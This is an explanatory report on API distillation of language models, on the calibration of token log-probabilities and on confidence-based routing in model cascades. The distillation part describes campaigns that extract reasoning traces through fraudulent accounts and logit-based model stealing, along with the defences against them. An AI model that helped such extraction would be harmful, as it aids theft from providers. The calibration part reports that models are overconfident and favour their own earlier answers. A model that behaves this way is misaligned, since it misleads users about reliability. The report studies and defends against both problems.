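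*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes a third position, which resembles the engineers'. It accepts that text from leading models is useful, especially for giving a model an initial ability to reason before reinforcement learning improves it. But it denies that such text is the main reason for Chinese laboratories' progress, and predicts that losing access to it would not hamper them much. One can agree with Greenblatt and Lambert that training on text works and still think that companies exaggerate its importance.

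### Models trained on text alone

The best-known case of learning from text alone is the distillation of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning traces generated by R1, and Nie and colleagues cite this as a demonstration that reasoning ability can pass to a student without access to logits. DeepSeek had access to all of R1's logits but trained the students on text, so they did not need to share R1's vocabulary.

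Later research has tried to establish what the traces contribute. Developers often fine-tune a student on a teacher's traces and then improve it with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell which step produced the ability. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that studies comparing fine-tuning on traces alone with reinforcement learning alone have reached conflicting results. A student's strong performance therefore isn't enough to show that its teacher's traces caused it. A fair test would give two students the same later training and vary only the text they start from.

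Other researchers have tried to make traces less useful to a student while keeping them readable. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) altered the teacher's next-token distribution before drawing each token. The resulting traces were significantly less effective for training, and the teacher still performed well. The provider doesn't have to hide anything, but every user receives text from the altered distribution. In September 2026, US security agencies advised providers to change responses only when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

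### What companies report about reasoning traces

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1%, to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, tool use and coding. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades provide a reward for reinforcement learning without any probabilities. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that US allegations of this kind lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique.

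OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, 2026, reports a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning traces, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. OpenAI says it protects the traces because they can contain information that the model left out of its final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities.

Both companies have tested how much a student loses when it gets summaries instead of full traces. Anthropic trained students on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the scores as 80.4% with full traces and 71.8% with summaries. The student trained on summaries therefore failed nearly one and a half times as many problems as the one trained on full traces.

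These figures cannot show how much the student learned from Claude in total because they don't include its score before training. If it started at 70%, training on summaries produced almost no improvement, but if it started at 40%, summaries produced most of the gain that full traces did.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks and described it in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries. This is close to the fair test described above, and it suggests that brief reinforcement learning does not make up for the detail missing from the summaries. O'Shei gives no scores, so the report shows which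 students did better but not by how much.

The companies also report that their protections have become much more effective. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. According to O'Shei, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning in an internal OpenAI test fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's figure is an estimate based on what real distillers obtained, while OpenAI's covers only attempts by its own testers, and attackers may find other methods.

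Protecting the traces has drawbacks. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. Some developers had to update their software, and the filters occasionally block legitimate requests, though Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because a trace often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

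### What withholding log-probabilities prevents

If an API returns only text, the student can't be trained on the teacher's soft labels or through the usual form of on-policy distillation. A caller can still ask the teacher to grade the student's answer in words, but one grade for a 500-token answer gives less guidance than a score for each token. If the provider also removes logit bias, the caller loses the known methods for recovering the hidden dimension and output layer from an API.

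None of this stops a caller from collecting answers and training on them, because a provider has to return answers to be useful to its customers. Reasoning models already return few or no log-probabilities, and the companies' recent defences mostly concern text. Tests at Anthropic and OpenAI show that hiding the reasoning traces does reduce what a student model can learn.

A developer who wants full distributions can also get them from an open model. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. They may also be easier to distil from, because developers can modify them. Restrictions on closed APIs matter to such a developer only to the extent that closed models are better.

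## Whether token probabilities measure how often a model is right

Developers may want a model's log-probabilities to help them decide which answers to trust. In OpenAI's example of classifying headlines, the model answered "Art" with a probability of 97%. This means the model would write "Art" about 97% of the time if it answered the same prompt many times. To find out whether answers with that probability are right 97% of the time, a developer has to compare them with known answers.

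### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

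$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

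$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2$$

In the example, a right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while the wrong one adds 0.81. The ten terms sum to 2.25, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.225. Lower scores are better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer always scores 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

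A score can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse. Here are the same ten answers with other confidences attached:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.386 | 0.384 | 1.00 |

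The probabilities in the third row are perfectly calibrated but don't help in deciding which answers to check. Those in the last row are badly overconfident, yet a cut-off at 0.985 would catch every mistake. A developer who wants to pass doubtful answers to a person or a stronger model mainly needs good ranking. One who has to estimate how many errors will get through also needs calibration.

### Reading the confidence in a label

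Suppose a model has to judge whether a claim is true, and the API returns this top-5 list for the first token of its answer:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "True" | 0.50 |
| " True", with a space in front | 0.20 |
| "False" | 0.18 |
| "true" | 0.06 |
| "The" | 0.03 |

Three of the tokens are spellings of the same label, so the caller adds their probabilities and gets 0.76. The unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.03 and may include other spellings, so the true total is between 0.76 and 0.79. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting the missing spellings as zero, which gives a lower limit. This works only if the API reports probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If it rescales the listed tokens' probabilities to sum to 1, the paper's fallback is to count repeated answers.

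The caller should also check the total probability of the valid labels, which is 0.94 here. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) used top-5 lists from seven models, including GPT-5.4, to study how the models chose a number from 0 to 30. It flagged cases in which the valid answers on the list had a total probability below 0.90 and excluded them from analyses that needed the whole distribution. With 31 options and five places on the list, a model that spreads its probability widely can easily fail this check.

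The probability of a numerical answer is harder to calculate when the model writes the number digit by digit. The probability of "23" is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after it, and "2" is the full answer only if the next token ends the text. But the API lists second-digit probabilities only for the first digit the model actually wrote. If that was a 2, the caller can calculate the probabilities of "23" and "27" but needs another request for "17".

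Many researchers divide each label's probability by the total for the valid labels, which raises "True" from 0.76 to 0.81. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared results with and without this division for five small open models on five benchmarks with five prompts each. The ECE changed by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral 7B classifying the sentiment of film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 without the division and 0.066 with it. Changes were largest for prompts that a model often answers by starting with something other than a label. Dividing then gives the relative probabilities of the labels at a position where the model was unlikely to write any of them, which the caller can detect from a low coverage figure.

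*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) also adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True" and "False" and uses the difference between the totals as its measure of certainty, but sets this to 1 whenever the two most likely tokens belong to the same label. In the example above, this would turn a difference of 0.58 into complete certainty, although "False" has a probability of 18%. The totals already account for the different spellings, so the exception only discards information.

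### Scoring an answer of several tokens

For a longer answer, the caller has one log-probability per token and has to combine them. Adding them gives the log-probability of the exact text. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives a length-averaged score, which as a probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A third option is to take the least likely token. Consider three answers:

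| Answer | Sum, as a probability | Average, as a probability | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two tokens at 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: nine tokens at 0.95, one at 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| C: ten tokens at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing the token log-probabilities ranks A above B because A is short. Averaging them ranks B above A, although B's low-probability token might be the date or name on which the whole answer depends. The lowest-token score detects that token, but it falls just as much when the model divides its probability between "big" and "large". None of the three scores estimates how often such answers are right until someone has compared it with known results.

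Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, ignore most of the answer. For short factual questions, they look at the first token that carries content, skipping openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale them to sum to 1, and calculate

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled list. The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. The idea is that a model unsure whether to name Marlowe or Shakespeare will already be split at the start of the name. Gabriel and Wang did not test shorter lists, such as the 20 tokens that OpenAI's API allows.

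The text before the answer has a larger effect than the method of combining tokens. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models to four sets of questions and measured each answer's length-averaged score once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568. After the original prompt, they were 0.732 and 0.757. The ECE was about 0.31 both times, because the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt.

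This problem arises when a developer uses prompt log-probabilities to score an existing answer in a new setting. It doesn't affect log-probabilities for generated tokens, because those always come from the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang also found that a correction fitted in one of these settings did not carry over to the other.

### One answer in several wordings

Even an ideal way of combining token probabilities gives the probability of only one wording, and most answers can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and "Lyon" has the remaining 0.1. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5, but the model names Paris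 90% of the time.

With a single-token label, the caller can add up the spellings on the list. There is no such list for whole sentences. The caller can instead have the model answer the same question repeatedly and group the answers by meaning. In a method that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar published in 2023, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $P(C)$ is the share of answers in group $C$, the semantic entropy is

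$$H = -\sum_C P(C) \log P(C)$$

The four texts in the example have an ordinary entropy of 1.17. Grouping them by meaning leaves only two answers, Paris and Lyon, with a semantic entropy of 0.33. This figure is lower because there is little doubt about the answer itself. The caller can use the largest group's share, here 0.9, as a confidence.

Grouping samples by meaning removes the effect of wording, but neither semantic entropy nor token probabilities can detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. If every sample names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is zero.

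### How well calibrated models are

Calibration depends heavily on training. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, tends to produce good calibration. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, can reduce it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described an early and widely cited case, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

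The finished GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They compared each base model with its post-trained version, reading the probabilities of the letters A to D:

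| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the accuracy of every model but made its calibration worse. The average expected calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.220. Part of the increase came from the chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns. When the researchers gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models, the average was 0.193, so the training itself caused most of the increase.

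Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% probability on a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability to other answers, and pre-training tends to find such easy improvements. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Many post-training methods reward good answers instead of accurate probabilities, so they don't push the model to correct this kind of mismatch.

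They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on example answers was better calibrated than one also trained on human preferences.

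Base models lost their calibration in the opposite direction, becoming underconfident, when they wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often had only a modest lead over the others. This fits the explanation, because a model that has to work out an answer cannot predict it in advance.

Calibration also depends on the task. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, the ECE of token probabilities was typically below 0.05 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but it was 0.55 for GPT-4o on AI2D, which asks about diagrams. A developer therefore can't assume that a calibration figure from a published benchmark holds for another use of the same model.

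### Recalibration with labelled answers

A developer who knows the right answers to a sample of questions can correct the confidences without changing the model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$, just as the temperature setting does when a model writes text. A caller who has only probabilities for the labels can do the same thing, because the unknown constant in the logits cancels:

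$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two labels and $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.55. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the right answers in the sample the highest total log-probability. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this method was the simplest and fastest of those it compared, and often the most effective.

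Temperature scaling does not always reduce calibration error enough. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained on human preferences had a calibration error of 0.195. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.113, while further training designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024. That training changes the model itself, so it isn't an option for someone who has only log-probabilities. Calibration error alone is also a poor target. When the researchers trained a model only to reduce it, the error fell to nearly zero, but accuracy dropped to 25%, the level of random guessing.

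Recalibration also works on confidence that a model states in words. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used 1,000 labelled examples per task to correct the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated when rating texts. On one task, rating dominance in the EmoBank emotion data, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.624 to 0.351. Platt scaling, which can also shift all confidences up or down, reduced it to 0.005.

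The Brier scores help explain the difference. Temperature scaling can move a single confidence towards 0.5 but not past it. Its Brier score was 0.251, almost the same as a confidence of 0.5 on every answer would give. If the confidences were all near 0.5, an ECE of 0.351 would mean that about 15% of the answers were right. Platt scaling can move confidences below 0.5, and its Brier score was 0.130, but a constant confidence of 0.15 would have scored slightly better, at about 0.127. The Platt-scaled confidences therefore matched the model's low overall accuracy but apparently did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

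The labelled examples should come from the same task and prompt that the developer will use. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that calibration gets worse when the test data differ from the training data. The sample also has to be large enough. If 100 answers fall in one bin and 80 are right, the standard error of the bin's accuracy is 4 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

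### Stated confidence and repeated sampling as substitutes

A caller whose API returns only text can ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, or send the question several times and see how often the answers agree. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared these methods on Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over four classification tasks, with costs relative to asking for the label alone:

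| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Stated number, using digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |
| Stated numbers for two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Average stated number from four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |

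Token probabilities took the least computation, but asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave better results on both measures. Sampling did poorly for the amount of computation it used. Asking for two guesses with a confidence for each worked best, and it doesn't require log-probabilities.

However, the confidence levels a model states are coarse. On a set of film reviews, the model used only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. A developer who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of the answers, because the next looser cut-off fell just short of that target.

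The method in the third row of the table solves this by combining the two sources. Suppose the model writes "95". It gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The expected value is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 91. This calculation treats the two digits as independent because the API does not show what the second digit would have been after an 8. With this method, the developer had to reject only 28.1% of the reviews. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simpler variant that fixes the start of the number as "0." and averages over the ten possible next digits.

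On factual questions, token probabilities indicated correctness better than the confidence models stated. Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions. Their first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for ten samples grouped by meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its advantage over sampling was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, but it required about one eleventh as much generation. Kim and Kang also found that token scores did better than stated confidence. In the prompt that produced the answers, token scores had an AUROC of 0.757 and an ECE of 0.308, compared with 0.702 and 0.433 for stated confidence.

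Stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the five small models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested were right 16% to 29% of the time. The ECE ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence and from 0.09 to 0.50 for token probabilities. On easier benchmarks the difference was usually small, and stated confidence sometimes had the lower error. A model may also fail to give a usable number. With one prompt, Mistral 7B gave a usable number for only 0.2% of film reviews.

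A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose message contains it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference was 16 points when they instead asked whether the answer was correct and read the probability of "true" from the log-probabilities. With either method, a developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking about it.

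### The sampling error of repeated answers

Repeated sampling gives only an estimate of the model's probabilities. If the model gives an answer with probability $p$, and the caller draws $n$ independent samples, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an answer with a probability of 0.7, the error falls slowly:

| Samples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.229 |
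| 10 | 0.145 |
| 30 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |

Halving the error takes four times as many requests. Four samples can produce only five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which helps explain why this method ranked answers so poorly in Merdjanovska and colleagues' comparison. The caller has to sample at temperature 1 to estimate the model's original probabilities.

When all the samples agree, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. Braun and colleagues instead use an exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to calculate a lower limit on the true probability. If all 30 samples give the same answer, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is at least 0.90. Raising that limit to 0.95 takes 60 samples that all agree, and raising it to 0.99 takes 300. An API that returns log-probabilities can show the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 in one request.

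That advantage applies to measuring the model's probability, not how often it is right. If a model gives wrong answers with a probability of 0.99, a thousand samples will only confirm that probability, and the developer will still need labelled answers to discover the mistake.

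## Routing queries between models by token confidence

A cascade is a system that automatically has a stronger model redo doubtful answers. In a two-model cascade, the cheap model answers every query, and its API returns the log-probability of each token it wrote. A program combines these into one score, such as their average. The program returns the cheap model's answer if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the query to the strong model and returns that model's answer.

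### What a cascade costs

Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs per query of the cheap and the strong model, and $r$ the share of queries that the cascade passes on. The average cost is

$$c_1 + r\,c_2$$

With $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 20$ and $r = 0.3$, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, which is 65% less than sending everything to the strong model. The cascade saves money as long as $r$ is below $1 - c_1/c_2$, which is 95% here. If the cheap model cost 10 instead of 1, the average would be 16 and the break-even point would be 50%.

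A price ratio of 20 is realistic. Bouchard (2026) calculated in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that a thousand problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH cost about $0.06 with Llama 3.1-8B and $1.40 with DeepSeek-V3.

The formula holds only if $c_2$ is the average cost of the queries that the cascade actually passes on, which may be longer than the rest. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, measured running times for three pairs of open models in which the larger model had two to four times as many parameters as the smaller. Passing on a quarter of the queries took 27.5% to 58.2% less time than using the larger model for all of them. Passing on half took 0.9% to 32.3% less time, and the smallest savings came from cascades that passed on unusually long inputs.

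### Choosing the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer runs both models on queries with known answers. Here are ten, in order of the cheap model's score:

| Score | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | wrong | right |
| 0.48 | wrong | right |
| 0.55 | right | right |
| 0.62 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.70 | wrong | right |
| 0.78 | right | right |
| 0.84 | right | right |
| 0.90 | right | wrong |
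| 0.95 | wrong | right |
| 0.98 | right | right |

Each threshold gives one point on a curve of cost against accuracy. The last column shows the expected accuracy if the cascade passed on the same number of queries at random:

| Threshold | Passed on | Average cost | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 5 | 70% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 11 | 80% | 65% |
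| 0.92 | 80% | 17 | 70% | 74% |
| 1 | 100% | 21 | 80% | 80% |

A confidence threshold of 0.75 matches the strong model's accuracy at about half its price. Raising the threshold to 0.92 lowers accuracy, because it sends the query at 0.90 to the strong model, which gets it wrong. Correcting the mistake at 0.95 requires a threshold so high that the developer loses nearly all of the savings.

A threshold that suits a few queries may not suit others, so Bouchard chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and measured accuracy on the other half.

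A developer who knows the value $V$ of a right answer can also calculate when to stop passing queries to the strong model. Passing on a query is worthwhile when the strong model's chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than $c_2/V$. With $c_2 = 20$ and $V = 50$, the difference has to be more than 40 percentage points.

This calculation needs the probability that an answer is right, which a raw score doesn't give. *UCCI* (2026) takes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens and averages it across the answer. It then uses labelled answers to fit a curve that converts the average gap into a chance of error, requiring only that a smaller gap never gives a lower chance. Finally, it picks the cheapest threshold that meets its target on held-out data.

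### Why answer length distorts the score

Summing log-probabilities penalizes long answers, but Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Model Cascades* that averaging them overcorrects. When they used two sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 model to translate from French to English, routing by the average sent too many short answers to the larger model. The small model's confidence was lowest on the first tokens of an answer and rose later, so the later tokens raised the average for long answers.

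Suppose the first two tokens of every answer have a probability of 0.6 and all later ones 0.95:

| Answer | Sum, as a probability | Average, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 20 tokens | 0.14 | 0.91 |

The model was equally unsure at the start of both answers. A cascade that uses the sum of the token log-probabilities would send the long answer's query to the next model first, while one that uses the average would send the short answer's query first.

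Length is still relevant, though. The small model's longest translations often repeated the same phrase over and over. A rule based on perfect knowledge of both models' quality also sent longer answers to the large model more often, but this tendency was weaker than with the sum.

Gupta and colleagues instead sorted the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and used the value at a fixed place in the order, called a quantile. Quantile 0 is the log-probability of the least likely token, and in the translations it picked out repetitions and garbled characters. Quantile 0.8 is the value that four fifths of the tokens fall below, and using it tended to send queries with short, uncertain answers to the larger model.

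No single quantile worked everywhere. The table shows the change in the area under the curve of quality against share passed on, compared with random choice:

| Task | Sum | Average | Quantile 0 | Quantile 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
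| Swahili questions (TyDiQA) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

The learned rule is a small neural network that takes the quantiles, the sum and the average as input. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues trained it to recognize queries that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right. This rule was the most reliable method overall, although the plain sum did better on the Swahili questions.

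Training a routing rule doesn't always help. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a learned rule did no better than sending the answers with the lowest top probability to another model.

### How much accuracy the scores add

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, paired three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score was the average log-probability of the small model's answer, and the questions came from MMLU-Pro. The table gives averages over the three models. The random column is a straight line between the accuracies of the small and large models:

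| Passed on | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Sending 40% of the questions to Claude raised accuracy by 20 points. Choosing those questions at random would have raised it by 17, because Claude was much better than the other model, so using log-probabilities to choose them added 3. A report that a cascade keeps most of the strong model's accuracy is therefore little evidence that the confidence score works, unless it includes a comparison with random selection.

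Bouchard tested a wider range of cascades, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine scores. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same money. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the other 17.

Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a score can add. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of the cheap and strong models. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC of the cheap model's score for its own answers, and $A_2$ the AUROC of the same score for the strong model's answers. The gain over random choice, averaged over all possible shares passed on, is

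$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right)$$

If the models' accuracies are 0.60 and 0.85, with $A_1 = 0.75$ and $A_2 = 0.60$, the gain is 4.7 percentage points. If $A_2$ rises to 0.85, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points, because the cheap model's score then mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, and the cascade sends the strong model questions that it also gets wrong.

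Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, scores with an AUROC of 0.90 for the cheap model beat random choice by 3.2 points when they reflected only that model's mistakes, but did 1.8 points worse than random choice when they mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models. A good AUROC for the cheap model is therefore not enough to show that a cascade will work. The scores Bouchard calculated from real models had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80.

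For routing to help, the larger model also has to be better at the task, and it may not be. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference*, the small model was right 92.7% of the time on its specialized task, and the much larger Gemma 4 31B only 87.5%. Sending Gemma the 10% of queries on which the small model was least confident gave 93.4% accuracy, which may not be a real improvement, and sending it the least confident half gave 87.7%.

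A cascade sometimes appears to be more accurate than either of its models. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model choosing commands in a game was right 56% of the time. Passing its least confident 30% of decisions to a reasoning model raised accuracy to 75%, compared with 69% for the reasoning model alone. A cascade can outperform both models when they make different mistakes, but the margins of error here overlapped, so *System Switch* claims only that the cascade beat random choice and matched the reasoning model's accuracy with a fraction of its calls.

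### Routers that read only the query

A router can also choose between models before either answers. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), HybridLLM predicts how difficult a query is, and RouteLLM learns from human preferences between strong and weak models' answers. Neither approach needs log-probabilities.

The cheap model then answers only the queries that aren't sent to the expensive one, so the average cost is $(1-r)c_1 + r\,c_2$. In the first example, this is 6.7 instead of the cascade's 7, which hardly matters. With a cheap model that costs 10, it is 13 instead of 16. A router is also faster. Nguyen's router took less than a millisecond, while the cascade had to wait 1.5 to 4.8 seconds for the small model's answer.

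Nguyen's router was nearly as good as log-probabilities at predicting the small models' mistakes on questions like those in its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.662 against 0.681. On TriviaQA, which was not in its training data, its AUROC fell to 0.546, close to chance, while log-probabilities reached 0.782. The router had learned which MMLU-Pro topics were hard, which helped little with trivia. However, it was a simplified version of RouteLLM trained on 1,000 examples, and the full system might transfer better.

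Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, point out that waiting for an answer is worthwhile only if its quality can be estimated much better from the answer than from the question. They tested this on classification tasks with three Gemma models, using log-probabilities to estimate quality. An ordinary threshold cascade scored 54.3 on a measure of accuracy across all budgets, below both a router (64.4) and mixing the models at random (61.7). On SWE-bench, they assumed that software tests could check each answer, which is a much stronger check than log-probabilities. There, with ten models, their improved cascade scored 53.2 and the router 40.5.

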